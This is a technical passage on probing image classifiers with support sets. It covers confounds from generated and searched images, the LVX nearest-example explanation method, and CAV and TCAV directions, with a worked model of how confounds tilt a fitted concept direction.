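With so few prompts, a difference of 10 points between two generators means little. The gap between colour and the other attributes is much larger, which is a problem for probing because textures and shapes are among the attributes analysts study most often. The generators date from 2023 and 2024 and the prompts were deliberately difficult, so simple prompts to current models should succeed more often.

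A misplaced attribute matters less if the analyst builds the feature vector by averaging the layer's values over all positions, because stripes on a vase then contribute in much the same way as stripes on a cup. It matters more when the vector keeps the positions, or when the attribute is a part, such as floppy ears on the wrong animal. Prompts with only one object avoid most of the problem. Their images may still lack the attribute, but a person can usually see when that happens.

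### House style and low variety

Images from one generator often resemble one another in lighting, colour and composition. Astolfi and colleagues remark that GPT-Image-1 follows instructions precisely but often produces images "with recurring styles", though they did not measure this. A style is hard to notice when every image in the set has it, but giving the same prompts to a second generator can help reveal it.

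Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) automated that comparison in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*. A vision-language model compares two rows of images made from the same prompt, one row per generator, and lists visible differences, such as "flames". CLIP then checks each difference on many prompts. For "flames", a prompt counts if the first generator's images match the word above a set threshold and match it better than the second generator's images by a set margin. A language model describes what the counted prompts have in common, writes new prompts from that description, and revises the description according to how many of the new prompts reproduce the difference.

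With this method, Dunlap and colleagues found that the generator PixArt added flames to prompts about anger and wet streets to prompts about sadness and solitude, whereas SDXL-Lightning did not. SDXL-Lightning drew circular mandala designs for abstract prompts with cosmic themes. A support set for "angry" made with PixArt could therefore partly be a support set for fire. But the method finds only differences between the generators, so if both make every wedding cake white, the whiteness will not appear in the list.

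Larger generators may also produce less varied images when the prompt leaves details open. Teotia and colleagues measured each generator's balance as 1 minus the average size of *S* on the prompts without descriptions, so a generator that favoured no attribute would score 1. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.815 and one with 12 billion scored 0.785. The difference is small and comes from only four models, but it is consistent with the loss of variety that Adamkiewicz and colleagues found in newer generators.

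### What a search engine selects

A search engine chooses images largely by the text around them and the prominence of the pages that contain them. This favours pictures in which somebody had a reason to mention the attribute. A shop writes "striped" beside a shirt to distinguish it from other shirts, while few people would write "striped" beside a zebra. The results for "striped" therefore lean towards clothes for sale, and product photographs have other confounds: a plain white background, even lighting and a single centred object. Stock photographs show posed scenes and sometimes an agency's watermark. Other results show the query as printed text, for example on a label or a book cover, and a network that responds to lettering may separate the two sets by the letters.

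Ambiguous words also lead to images without the attribute. "Spotted" describes a leopard, but it also appears in headlines about celebrities seen at an airport. Adding a noun, as in "spotted fabric", usually makes the meaning clear but limits the set to fabric.

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared the gender balance in image search results with US census data. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker", and hired people to judge the gender of the faces. They scored each category from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men). For 685 occupations that also appear in the census, the average score was 0.15 in the images (about 58% men) and 0.08 in the census (about 54% men).

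The result held when Guilbeault and colleagues searched from five other cities around the world and when they collected more images per category. So an analyst who wants pictures of people at work, perhaps for "apron" or "hard hat", can't remove the skew by collecting more images. Gender is relatively easy to count, but the search engine's selection also affects which settings, ages and clothing appear.

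One direct comparison suggests that generated images are more stereotyped than retrieved ones. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (Gandhi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 images of eye doctors from four generators with 1,000 from four search engines, collected in September 2024. Stethoscopes appeared in 17% of the generated images and 2% of the retrieved ones, white coats in 68% and 53%, and glasses in 45% and 30%. Eye doctors rarely need a stethoscope, so the generators seem to have depicted a generic doctor.

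The generators also varied more than the search engines. The share of men ranged from 54% with Firefly to 84% with Grok-2, whereas the search engines did not differ significantly in gender or age. Changing the generator may therefore alter the confounds much more than changing the search engine. Wording could explain part of the contrast between generators and search engines, because Gandhi and colleagues began the generators' prompts with "Profile photo of a" but left that phrase out of the search queries.

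### Generated images among the search results

Retrieved sets now include AI-generated images as well as photographs, though the evidence on how common these are in search results is anecdotal. PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren’t Happy* (2024) describes a screenshot of fifteen Google results for "baby peacock", of which only four were real. PetaPixel's own search also returned several generated images. This query may return more of them than most, since young peacocks look plain and invented ones are more appealing.

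Ranking can make the problem worse. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) compared real and generated images with similar content and found that image-text matching models tended to rank the generated images higher, even though they fit the query no better. This bias grew when the models' training data included generated images. An analyst who sorts web images with such a model may therefore favour generated ones unintentionally.

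Checking by eye is a weak safeguard against AI-generated images. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to tell real images from ones made with Midjourney, and they were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Pavão had chosen difficult cases, so an ordinary page of search results may be easier. DuckDuckGo has a setting that hides AI-generated images. Another precaution is to search LAION-5B, which was released in March 2022, a few months before the public release of Stable Diffusion.

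The distinction between generated and retrieved images may become even less clear. Google announced in July 2026 that it was adding image generation to the summaries at the top of its search results, according to PPC Land's *google brings image generation into ai overviews as google images turns 25* (2026). Generated pictures appeared with recipe results in August. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With AI-Generated Images In The Wild (Test Paused)* (2026) reports that Google called this a small experiment and stopped it.

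### Templates and filters

Analysts introduce some confounds themselves. For example, the texture template of Astolfi and colleagues adds close-up framing and natural light to every image. Removing those words from the template is not enough, because the generator then supplies its own framing. A better solution is to use the same template for the control images, with "dotted" or "plain" in place of "striped". Varying the framing at random in both sets also works, and it shows the stripes at several scales.

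A CLIP filter can also narrow the set. The images with the highest scores are likely to show the attribute large, unobscured and in familiar surroundings, so a strict filter may remove images of faint stripes, partly hidden stripes and stripes on an elephant along with those that have no stripes. This is an inference from how CLIP learns to match images with captions, but Teotia and colleagues observed a related effect in the model they used for scoring. When they used the text "a metal dining table in a living room", the living room contributed to the score, so they shortened the text to "a metal dining table". An analyst can do the same when filtering.

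A remedy for missing attributes can thus make the set narrower, and a high guidance scale has the same drawback. When Teotia and colleagues raised the scale from 2.0 to 7.5 in one generator, their measure of how well requested attributes appeared rose from 0.261 to 0.315, but their measure of balance on prompts without descriptions fell from 0.839 to 0.802. When it is easy to generate more images, a moderate scale is better for probing, because the analyst can discard images that lack the attribute but can't restore by filtering the kinds of stripe that a high scale left out.

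## Locating an attribute by its nearest example images

The most direct way to use support sets is to find the one containing the image closest to a new photograph. Yang and Wang's LVX (Language Model as Visual Explainer) does this for many attributes at once. It arranges each category's attributes in a tree and gives every node its own support set. If a network labels a photograph "dog", the explanation consists of the nodes in the dog tree whose images lie nearest to the photograph in feature space.

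### A tree of attributes for each category

A language model such as ChatGPT writes the trees. Yang and Wang give it an example of the output they want and a prompt of the form "This is a dog because". The resulting tree has four main branches (concepts, substances, attributes and environments), which divide into finer properties. A second prompt asks for sentences describing each property. At this stage the tree depends only on the category's name, not on the network under study. Yang and Wang list as a limitation that the language model may be wrong about a category.

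The text at each node then serves as a query for Bing or Stable Diffusion. Yang and Wang built support sets this way for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain very small photographs.

| Collection | Categories | Attributes | Support images | Images per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 289 | 14,024 | 49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2,359 | 19,168 | 8 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 26,928 | 142,034 | 5 |

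The average for CIFAR-10 is well above the typical maximum of 30 images, perhaps because Yang and Wang pooled the images they gathered while explaining different networks. They also reuse a pooled image when it matches a new attribute. This saves time, but when two nodes share an image, its distance to a photograph is the same for both.

Yang and Wang filter the images with CLIP, keeping those whose cosine similarity to the text, averaged over three CLIP models, is above 0.5. Raw CLIP similarities are usually much lower (the threshold for Geng and colleagues' flute photographs was 0.249), so a threshold of 0.5 on raw scores would have removed almost every image. Yang and Wang's scores were probably on a different scale, and anyone repeating the procedure will have to choose a new threshold.

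### The distance from a photograph to a support set

The network turns each support image into a feature vector, taken from the last layer before the category scores. Let *P* be the set of vectors for one node's images, and let *q* be the vector of the photograph to be explained. Yang and Wang define the distance between them as

*D*(*q*, *P*) = min over *p* in *P* of −log(1 + 1/‖*q* − *p*‖²)

where ‖*q* − *p*‖² is the squared straight-line distance. *D* is always negative. It approaches zero for very distant images and falls without limit as an image gets closer, so their code adds a tiny constant to avoid an infinite value when two vectors coincide.

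The expression inside the minimum always rises with distance, so the node with the smallest *D* is the one with the closest image. The logarithm doesn't affect this ranking. It matters only when someone averages *D* over several nodes or photographs, because close matches then get most of the weight. Reducing a squared distance from 4 to 1 lowers *D* by 0.47, while reducing it from 100 to 97 lowers *D* by only 0.0003.

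Suppose an analyst compares a photograph of a zebra with two nodes that have three images each:

| Node | Squared distances | *D* | Median squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "striped" | 4, 5, 6 | −0.223 | 5 |
| "spotted" | 9, 10, 1 | −0.693 | 9 |

The last "spotted" image is a stray. It might be a zebra that the search engine returned by mistake, or a leopard in the same dry grass as the zebra. "Spotted" wins because of this one image, although the other two spotted images are further away than every striped one. Without it, "spotted" would have a *D* of −0.105 and lose. The median distance gives the right answer even with the stray included.

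Yang and Wang describe their distance as resilient to outliers. This is true of outliers far from the photograph, since the 10 in the table could be 1,000 without changing anything. But a stray image close to the photograph decides the result on its own. Large support sets are more exposed to this, because adding an image to a node can lower its *D* but never raise it. If the images of two nodes were equally likely to be close to the photograph, a node with 30 images would contain the closest one six times as often as a node with 5.

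The minimum does have an advantage over the median. A good support set for "striped" shows stripes on many things, and a photograph of a zebra should be close to only some of them. Suppose the photograph's squared distances are 4, 20 and 22 to images of a striped zebra, shirt and awning, and 9, 10 and 11 to images of three spotted animals. The minimum gives the correct answer, "striped", but the median gives "spotted" because all the spotted images show animals. Averaging the two smallest squared distances for each attribute works in the first example (4.5 against 5) but fails in this one (12 against 9.5).

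Distances alone cannot distinguish a stray image from a genuine close match, but the nearest-example rule always identifies the image that decided the result, so the analyst can look at it.

Which images are close to each other also depends on the network. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) takes a photograph of a vodka martini and compares its nearest neighbours in different networks, drawn from 100,000 images. In ConvNeXt, the neighbours show various types of cocktail glass, while in DINOv2 they are mostly pictures taken from above. With DINOv2, a support image might therefore match a photograph because of the camera angle, regardless of the attribute it was meant to show.

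### Revising the tree with training photographs

The first version of a tree contains whatever the language model associates with the category. To adapt it to the network, Yang and Wang send each training photograph to the nearest node in the tree of its labelled category. The visit count of a node *v* is

*C*(*v*) = the number of training photographs for which *v* has the smallest *D* in the tree

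They prune the least visited nodes and everything below them. For the most visited node, they ask the language model for finer attributes and collect images for those. When two categories share a node, such as "ear" for humans and dogs, they also ask the model how the two differ. They repeat the procedure five times.

Yang and Wang take a low count to mean that the network seldom recognises the attribute. But the attribute may instead be rare in the training photographs, or its support images may be so unlike ordinary photographs that nothing comes near them. If the images for a "floppy ears" node were cartoons, for example, the node could be rarely visited even though the network responds strongly to floppy ears in real dogs. A node with few images is also at a disadvantage against one with many.

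The counting rule causes another problem because each photograph counts only toward its nearest node. Suppose "floppy ears" is the second-nearest node for each of 1,000 dog photographs. It would have a count of zero and be pruned, even though it would appear in every explanation that lists the five nearest nodes. Counting all five would fix this. Before removing a node, an analyst could also replace its images with ones from another source and count again to see whether the original images caused the low count.

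### Agreement with human annotations

Yang and Wang needed photographs labeled with correct attribute trees to test the explanations, but no large dataset had them. They annotated 10,000 photographs each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 50,000 for ImageNet, using the same numbers of attributes as in their support sets. ChatGPT drafted the trees, several CLIP models proposed five attributes per photograph, and people checked the proposals and added missing attributes. LVX also relies on a language model and CLIP, so its vocabulary and errors may resemble those of the annotations.

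Yang and Wang call agreement with these annotations plausibility. Their main measure of it is the largest part that the two trees have in common, adjusted for their sizes:

overlap = 100 × (nodes in the common part) / √(nodes in one tree × nodes in the other)

Two ten-node trees that share three nodes would score 30. The table shows the average overlap for two networks on CIFAR-10. For every photograph, the constant baseline returns the whole initial tree of the predicted category, and the random baseline returns five nodes drawn from that tree.

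| Explanation | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 18.92 | 19.00 |
| LVX without refinement | 27.73 | 28.09 |
| Random | 28.95 | 28.96 |
| LVX with refinement | 30.24 | 31.09 |

LVX with refinement did best, and it also beat these baselines with every other network tested. But its margin over random nodes is only one or two points here. Without refinement, choosing the nearest nodes was slightly worse than choosing at random. The gain from refinement may come partly from pruning attributes that are rarely visible in photos of the category, which would improve the match with human annotations even if the nearest-node rule contributed nothing. Choosing nodes at random from the refined tree would measure that part of the gain.

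Yang and Wang also tried pruning nodes whose images produce weak activations on average. With this criterion, the overlap for ResNet-50 was 26.9 at best. Nearness to the training photographs is the better criterion by this measure, though the overlap still concerns what people see in the photograph.

Explanations scored higher for larger networks, and Yang and Wang conclude that larger networks make better explanations possible. On ImageNet, the overlap rose from 15.91 for the smallest vision transformer to 29.29 for the largest. The random baseline rose nearly as much, from 15.07 to 27.27, probably because a more accurate network more often predicts the right category, so the explanation comes from the right tree.

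In a user study, 37 people each saw 15 photographs with four explanations and chose the explanation that best matched each image. They chose LVX 57.7% of the time. TrDec, a decoder that Yang and Wang trained to produce trees using labels from CLIP, came second with 22.9%, and a version of LVX that gave only the single nearest node was chosen 15.7% of the time. These results show that people prefer the longer LVX explanations as descriptions of the photograph, but they can't show that the explanations describe the network, because participants had no information about what it computed.

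Yang and Wang also tested stability by adding noise to photographs and comparing the new explanations with the original ones. At the stronger of two noise levels, the overlap for ResNet-18 was 62.1 with LVX and 56.2 with TrDec. Stability is useful only alongside accuracy, since an explanation that depended only on the predicted category would score 100 whenever the category stayed the same.

### The faithfulness score

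Yang and Wang use a separate score for faithfulness, meaning that an explanation reflects the inner working of the network. It is the average distance between the photograph and the *N* nodes in its explanation:

score = (1/*N*) × the sum of *D*(*q*, *P*ᵥ) over the nodes *v* in the explanation

They average this over the test photographs, and lower is better. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, LVX scored −1.329, TrDec scored −0.236, and SubTree, a baseline that uses the most common subtree in the test set, scored −0.430. A score of −1.329 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.36, and −0.430 to about 1.9. On ImageNet, LVX scored −1.186 and SubTree scored −0.588.

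These results are largely circular. LVX chooses the nodes with the smallest *D*, and the score is the average *D* of the chosen nodes, so no method can beat LVX on this measure for a given tree and number of nodes. Suppose a tree has four nodes with distances of −0.9, −0.7, −0.4 and −0.1, and the explanation can include two. LVX picks the first two and scores −0.8. Any other pair scores worse, even if the network's decision depended entirely on the other two attributes.

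Refinement, which Yang and Wang say "explicitly minimizes" the score, increases the advantage. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the score from −0.822 to −1.329. The improvement carries over to new photographs, since refinement uses training photographs and the score uses test photographs, but both use the same support images.

The score also does not depend on the names of the nodes. Swapping the labels "striped" and "spotted" would make the explanations wrong without changing any distance or the score. The score therefore shows that LVX finds support images close to the photograph, but not whether they are close because of the attribute. A better test would build and refine the tree with images from one source, such as Bing, then measure the distances to new images of the same attributes from another source. If a node's closeness depended on particular pictures rather than the attribute,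 its distance would probably rise.

Comparisons between networks are even harder to interpret. A vision transformer scored −1.677 on CIFAR-10, lower than ResNet-50, but scores for different networks are comparable only if their features are first put on a common scale. Doubling every feature value and halving the final layer's weights would quadruple all squared distances without changing a network's predictions or nearest neighbours.

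### Defective images and the authors' remedies

Yang and Wang discuss three problems with their support sets. Some images don't show the intended attribute, or show other things too. The word "crane" can produce images of birds or building machinery, and a picture of "a dog with a long tail" also contains the dog's head and legs. Other images may differ in kind from the photographs the network has to classify. Biases in the image sources, such as the search and generator biases already described, may also carry over into the explanations.

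Their remedies for the first problem are CLIP filtering and clearer queries, such as "crane (bird)", which should remove many wrong images. Neither can separate the tail from the rest of the dog, because a correct picture also shows the head and legs.

Yang and Wang respond to the other two problems by saying that they use the support images only for explanations, never for training. The network therefore can't learn the images' biases, but those biases can still affect the explanations. If all the images for "long tail" show dogs on grass, a photograph of a dog on grass will be close to that node whether or not its tail is visible. The tree also has nodes for environments, but a nearby "grass" node doesn't prevent the "long tail" node from being nearby too.

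In a test on chest X-rays, Yang and Wang took the support images from the training data, so they did not differ in kind from the images the network had learned from. The network was a DenseNet-121 trained to detect 14 diseases. ChatGPT wrote a tree for each disease, and MedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, found the X-rays that best matched each node. An X-ray may show several diseases, whereas each photograph in the other experiments has only one label, so the explanation joins the trees for all the diseases the network detects.

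LVX agreed with the correct attributes better than the random and constant baselines did. But MedCLIP had also chosen those attributes, by selecting the five best matches for each disease in an X-ray, and no medical expert annotated them. If MedCLIP wrongly associates "visible fluid" with some other feature of the image, the error affects both the support set and the answers, and LVX scores higher for reproducing it. The test shows that the method can run on medical images, but it gives little reason to rely on the explanations in a diagnosis.

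### Training the network on its explanations

Yang and Wang also use the trees to improve the network, a step they call calibration. They find the LVX explanation for every training photograph, then continue training with an added loss term that pulls photographs closer together in feature space the more their explanations overlap. For ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 75.92% to 77.33% on CIFAR-100 and from 69.76% to 70.28% on ImageNet. The gains were larger on unusual images, such as the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, where the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet rose from 24.10% to 31.42%. In the X-ray test, the average score for detecting a disease rose from 0.812 to 0.821, where 0.5 is guessing, though scores fell slightly for pneumonia and fibrosis.

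The comparison is with the original networks, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training rather than the trees. Training with the same loss but shuffled explanations would help to separate the two effects. Calibration also weakens the argument that support-set biases can't affect the network, because the support images determine the explanations used in training, even though the images themselves aren't used.

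Calibration trains the network further and changes its feature space to fit the trees, so explanations of the calibrated network may be more accurate than those of the original. Higher accuracy after calibration is therefore not evidence that the original explanations were right. An analyst who wants to understand an existing network has to probe it before calibration.

### An explanation for every photograph

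LVX always picks the nearest node, so it gives an explanation even when none of the attributes in the tree applies, and *D* alone doesn't show whether the nearest node is close enough to count as a match. LVX also chooses only from the tree of the predicted category. In one of Yang and Wang's examples, a network mistook a white shark for a killer whale, and the explanation included "fins" and "wide tail flukes". They regard the flukes as a sign of what the network got wrong. They may be right, but the explanation could only list attributes of killer whales, so the flukes may just have been one of the least distant options.

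A limit on *D* would let the method return fewer attributes or none. The analyst could use photographs that people have confirmed to lack the attribute, and set the limit for each node so that, say, only 5% of them pass. This requires some labelled photographs, which LVX does not otherwise need.

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a method called FLUENT, which trains a separate predictor for each attribute on labelled images and measures how often it errs. Suppose a predictor for "fuzzy body" responds to 90% of fuzzy bees and 20% of other bees, and 30% of all bees are fuzzy. When the predictor responds, the probability that the bee is fuzzy is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. FLUENT combines such probabilities with the network's predicted label to choose among rules written by experts. For example, the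 rule for a green metallic sweat bee requires a green head and thorax and no fuzzy body.

An attribute can therefore be absent in FLUENT, whereas in LVX it can only be further away than others. FLUENT still forces a choice among rules, however, because it assumes that exactly one rule fits each image and selects the best-supported one. Mirhaji and colleagues are also more cautious in interpreting the result, presenting the chosen rule as an interpretation of the evidence in expert terms, not as a reconstruction of how the classifier reached its decision.

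### Closeness and the network's decision

Yang and Wang describe the nodes in an explanation as attributes that influenced the classification. The distance can't establish this, even if every support image is perfect. In the layer that LVX uses, the score of a category is a weighted sum of the feature values plus a constant. If *w* is the vector of weights, moving the photograph's vector *q* a fraction *ε* of the way towards a support vector *p* changes the score by

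*ε* × *w* · (*p* − *q*)

Suppose a feature space has two dimensions, the photograph is at *q* = (0, 0), and the category's weights are (1, 0), so its score depends only on the first feature. Support images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally close to the photograph, so LVX would treat them as equally good explanations. But moving from *q* towards (1, 0) raises the score, while moving towards (0, 1) has no effect on it.

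Similar methods that match a network's features to texts have the same weakness. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives the example of a photograph that a network classified as a cat. Text-To-Concept, which compares the features of the whole image with phrases, gave "cushions" as the explanation. The photograph did contain cushions, but they may not be what made the network choose "cat". The paper's own method finds the units that contributed most to the prediction, synthesises an image that activates them strongly, and matches that image with phrases. For the cat photograph, it gave "whisker spots".

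The same researchers later measured how often similarity is misleading (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026, *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*). They used the same kind of linear map to CLIP's space as Text-To-Concept. For each phrase, they found the direction in which a small change to the features most increased the similarity to that phrase, then computed whether the category's score rose or fell along it. They tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 130 candidate phrases for each prediction.

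In Yamauchi and colleagues' test of ResNet-50, the phrase most similar to the photograph had a direction that lowered the score of the predicted category in 39% of cases, compared with 86% for phrases chosen at random. Similarity is therefore informative but far from reliable. The figure was 3.6% when they chose the phrase with the greatest influence on the score, but this result is circular in the same way as LVX's faithfulness score, because it measures the quantity used to choose the phrase. The 39% figure is not circular, though it depends on how accurately the map to CLIP turns a phrase into a direction. They did not test LVX, which compares photographs with images and might do better or worse.

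One of their examples shows why the difference matters. A network classified a jay as a little blue heron. The most similar phrase was "bird in motion", which would suit many photographs of birds. The most influential phrase was "wetland habitat", and most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands.

An analyst can add a similar check to LVX by computing *w* · (*p* − *q*) for the images of each chosen node. A positive value means the prediction would strengthen if the input became more like those images, though this could be due to a confound, such as the grass in the "long tail" images.

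## Fitting a direction to the images, and how a confound tilts it

Under a nearest-image rule, one unrepresentative image can decide the result. Fitting a direction uses every image in the support and control sets, so one such image has little effect. But any property that most of the support images share strongly affects the fitted direction, whether or not it is the intended attribute.

### Two ways to compute a CAV

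Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the feature vectors of the support images from those of the control images. It labels an image *x* striped if *v* · *f*(*x*) + *b* is above zero, where *v* is a weight vector and *b* is a constant. The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The CAV is the vector *v*, which is perpendicular to that boundary. Analysts usually scale it to length 1, because only its direction matters.

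The usual classifiers are logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest images on either side. Many boundaries usually separate the training images perfectly, and the fitting procedure determines which one results. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues obtained noticeably different directions from the same kind of classifier when they changed only the fitting algorithm.

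The other way is to subtract one average from the other:

*v* = mean of *f*(*x*) over the support set − mean of *f*(*x*) over the control set

De Santis and colleagues compute their directions as differences of means in Visual-TCAV. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating Neural Space* that a classifier predicts the label from the features, while the difference of means solves the reverse problem of predicting the features from the label. Computing it requires no fitting algorithm and no choice of settings.

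### The TCAV score

A CAV describes how two sets of images differ. The TCAV score measures whether a category's score responds when the features move in that direction. Let *h* be the function that computes the score for "zebra" from the feature vector. The sensitivity of the score for one image is its rate of change along *v*:

*S*(*x*) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

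where ∇*h* is the gradient, the list of rates at which *h* changes with each feature. Kim and colleagues compute *S* for many images of the category and count how often it is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra images with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

If *S* is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of *S*, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one. In the last layer before the category scores, *h* is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the same for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1.

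Because even random images yield a CAV, Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They refit the CAV, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random control images each time, and check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. The test removed a spurious result in which "dotted" had a high score for zebras in one layer of a network. However, the support set stays the same in every run. If most of the striped images show dry grass, all 500 directions will include dry grass, and the score will pass the test even though it is partly due to the grass.

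Kim and colleagues also tested the method on networks whose behaviour they roughly knew. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the captions were correct. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions indicated how much it relied on them, and the TCAV scores for "caption" and "image" closely matched these estimates. For the caption support set, they randomly shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, which removed nearly everything else a viewer could recognise. Images retrieved from text keep their other content, which can tilt the fitted direction.

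The result also depends on the layer. *Explaining Explainability* describes CAVs for "striped" in several layers of a ResNet-50. Each CAV recognised stripes in new images with over 96% accuracy. In one late layer, the TCAV scores indicated that stripes make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, but in earlier layers they did not. An analyst who tests only one layer may therefore reach a conclusion that another layer contradicts.

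### Attributes that form several clusters

A support set for "striped" may contain images of zebras, shirts and awnings, which can lie far apart in feature space. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that nothing in a network's training requires one direction to separate such a mixture from the control images. In their example, a network can learn to distinguish tigers, zebras, lions and cows without putting the two striped animals on one side of a flat boundary and the other two on the opposite side.

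Suppose that in a two-dimensional feature space tigers lie at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows. The difference of means gives no direction either, because both groups have their mean at (0, 0).

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They use a kernel, a function κ of two feature vectors that is larger the closer the vectors are, and define a density at each point *y* of the feature space:

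ρ(*y*) = average of κ(*y*, support vector) − average of κ(*y*, control vector)

The attribute's region consists of the points where ρ is positive. For large sets, a support vector machine with the same kernel gives a similar region with less computation. Unlike the nearest-image rule, the density uses every example, and control images lower its value.

The TCAR score is the share of a category's images that fall inside the region. Because it involves no gradient, it measures how much the category overlaps with the attribute's examples, not whether the network uses the attribute. A region also doesn't protect against confounds. If most of the striped images show dry grass and few control images do, lions in dry grass may well fall inside the "striped" region.

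### How much a confound tilts the direction

A simple model shows how large the effect of a confound can be. Let *a* be 1 if an image has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let *z* be 1 or 0 in the same way for the confound. Suppose the feature vector is

*f*(*x*) = *a* · *u* + *z* · *w* + noise

Here *u* is the change that the attribute makes to the features, and *w* is the change that the confound makes. Assume that *u* has length 1, *u* and *w* are perpendicular, and the noise averages to zero in both sets. The attribute's true direction is then *u*.

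Every support image has the attribute, and a share *p* of them also have the confound, so their average is *u* + *pw*. No control image has the attribute, but a share *q* have the confound, so their average is *qw*. The difference of means is therefore

*v* = *u* + (*p* − *q*)*w*

and its cosine similarity with the true direction is

cos(*v*, *u*) = 1 / √(1 + (*p* − *q*)²‖*w*‖²)

Suppose 90% of the striped images show dry grass, 20% of the control images do, and grass changes the features 1.5 times as much as stripes do. Then *p* − *q* is 0.7, the confound contributes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 to the direction, and the cosine with the stripe direction is 1/√2.1025, or 0.69. The computed direction is 46 degrees from the stripe direction and slightly closer to the dry grass direction.

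The tilt depends only on the difference between *p* and *q*. If 90% of the control images also showed dry grass, the tilt would disappear, which is the reason to use matched controls.

Collecting more images doesn't remove the tilt. The table assumes 512 features, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, and sets that contain the confound in exactly the stated shares. It compares the computed direction with the true one and with the direction computed from a new support set and control set collected in the same way.

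| Images in each set | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine with a repeat of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.995 |

As the sets grow, the repeats agree almost perfectly, but the cosine with the true direction never rises above 0.69.

Disagreement between support sets is more informative than agreement. Suppose a second set has a confound of the same size that is perpendicular to the grass, such as white studio backgrounds. The two directions are *u* + 1.05*g* and *u* + 1.05*s*, where *g* and *s* are unit vectors for grass and studio backgrounds. They share only *u*, so their cosine is 1/2.1025, or 0.48, which is the product of their cosines with the true direction (0.69 × 0.69). The cosine would also be 0.48 if one direction were perfect and the other had that cosine with the truth, so the comparison shows that there is a problem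 but not which set has it. The same limitation applies to the cosines researchers have measured between generated and real sets.

The tilt can also reverse a TCAV score. Suppose the network's score for "lion" rises with dry grass and doesn't depend on stripes, so its gradient is *w*. Its sensitivity along the computed direction is 0.7 × 1.5², or about 1.6. This is positive for every image, so "striped" gets a TCAV score of 1 for lions. Suppose also that the network's score for "clownfish" rises with stripes and falls with grass, so its gradient is *u* − *w*. Its sensitivity to stripes alone is 1, but along the computed direction it is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so "striped" gets a TCAV score of 0 for clownfish instead of 1.

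### Where real networks depart from the model

In the model, stripes change the features by the same amount in every image. In a real network, stripes on a shirt may affect different features from stripes on a zebra, and the effect may depend on what else is in the image. The difference of means then includes the average effect of stripes over the striped objects in the support set, so a different mix of objects would give a different average even without a confound.

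The directions *u* and *w* also don't have to be perpendicular. A network that has mostly seen two properties together may respond to them in overlapping ways. If the cosine between *u* and *w* were 0.5, the cosine between *v* and *u* in the example would rise from 0.69 to 0.86, and if it were −0.5, it would fall to 0.46. With overlap, even the true direction of stripes has a component along the direction of grass, so an analyst who finds one can't tell from the vectors alone whether it comes from the images or the network.

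Real support sets also have many confounds. Ten perpendicular ones that each contribute a third as much as the attribute tilt the direction as far as the dry grass does, though none would look serious to someone checking the images. When the support set is generated and the control images are photographs, the generator's artifacts are in every support image and no control image, so *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. With ‖*w*‖ = 1.5, the cosine would then be 0.55.

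Finally, some support images may lack the attribute. If only 80% of the images are striped and the grass is as common as before, the attribute contributes 0.8 instead of 1, and the cosine falls from 0.69 to 0.61.

Position in the image can also be a confound if the feature vector keeps a separate value for each position. *Explaining Explainability* used support sets with stripes only on the left or only on the right, and the resulting CAVs had most of their weight on the same side as the stripes. Averaging over positions or adding mirrored copies of the images can reduce this effect.

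### Distractors and confounds

A distractor is a property that varies among the images but is equally common in both sets, such as brightness when the striped and the control images are equally bright on average. Its effect cancels in a difference of means, apart from sampling error. Pahde and colleagues prove this for any noise that averages zero and is independent of the label. They also prove that a distractor can tilt a classifier's direction away from the concept.

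For example, suppose stripes raise one feature by 1 and leave a second unchanged, while brightness raises or lowers both equally. A classifier can separate the images better by subtracting some of the second feature from the first, which cancels much of the variation from brightness. If brightness has a variance of 1 along the diagonal and each feature has a further noise variance of 0.1, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.83. This direction detects stripes well, but it is 40 degrees away from the direction in which stripes move the features, even though brightness is unrelated to which images are striped.

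The scale of the features causes a similar problem. If one feature's values become ten times larger, its entry in the difference of means also becomes ten times larger, as it should. In logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, its entry becomes ten times smaller.

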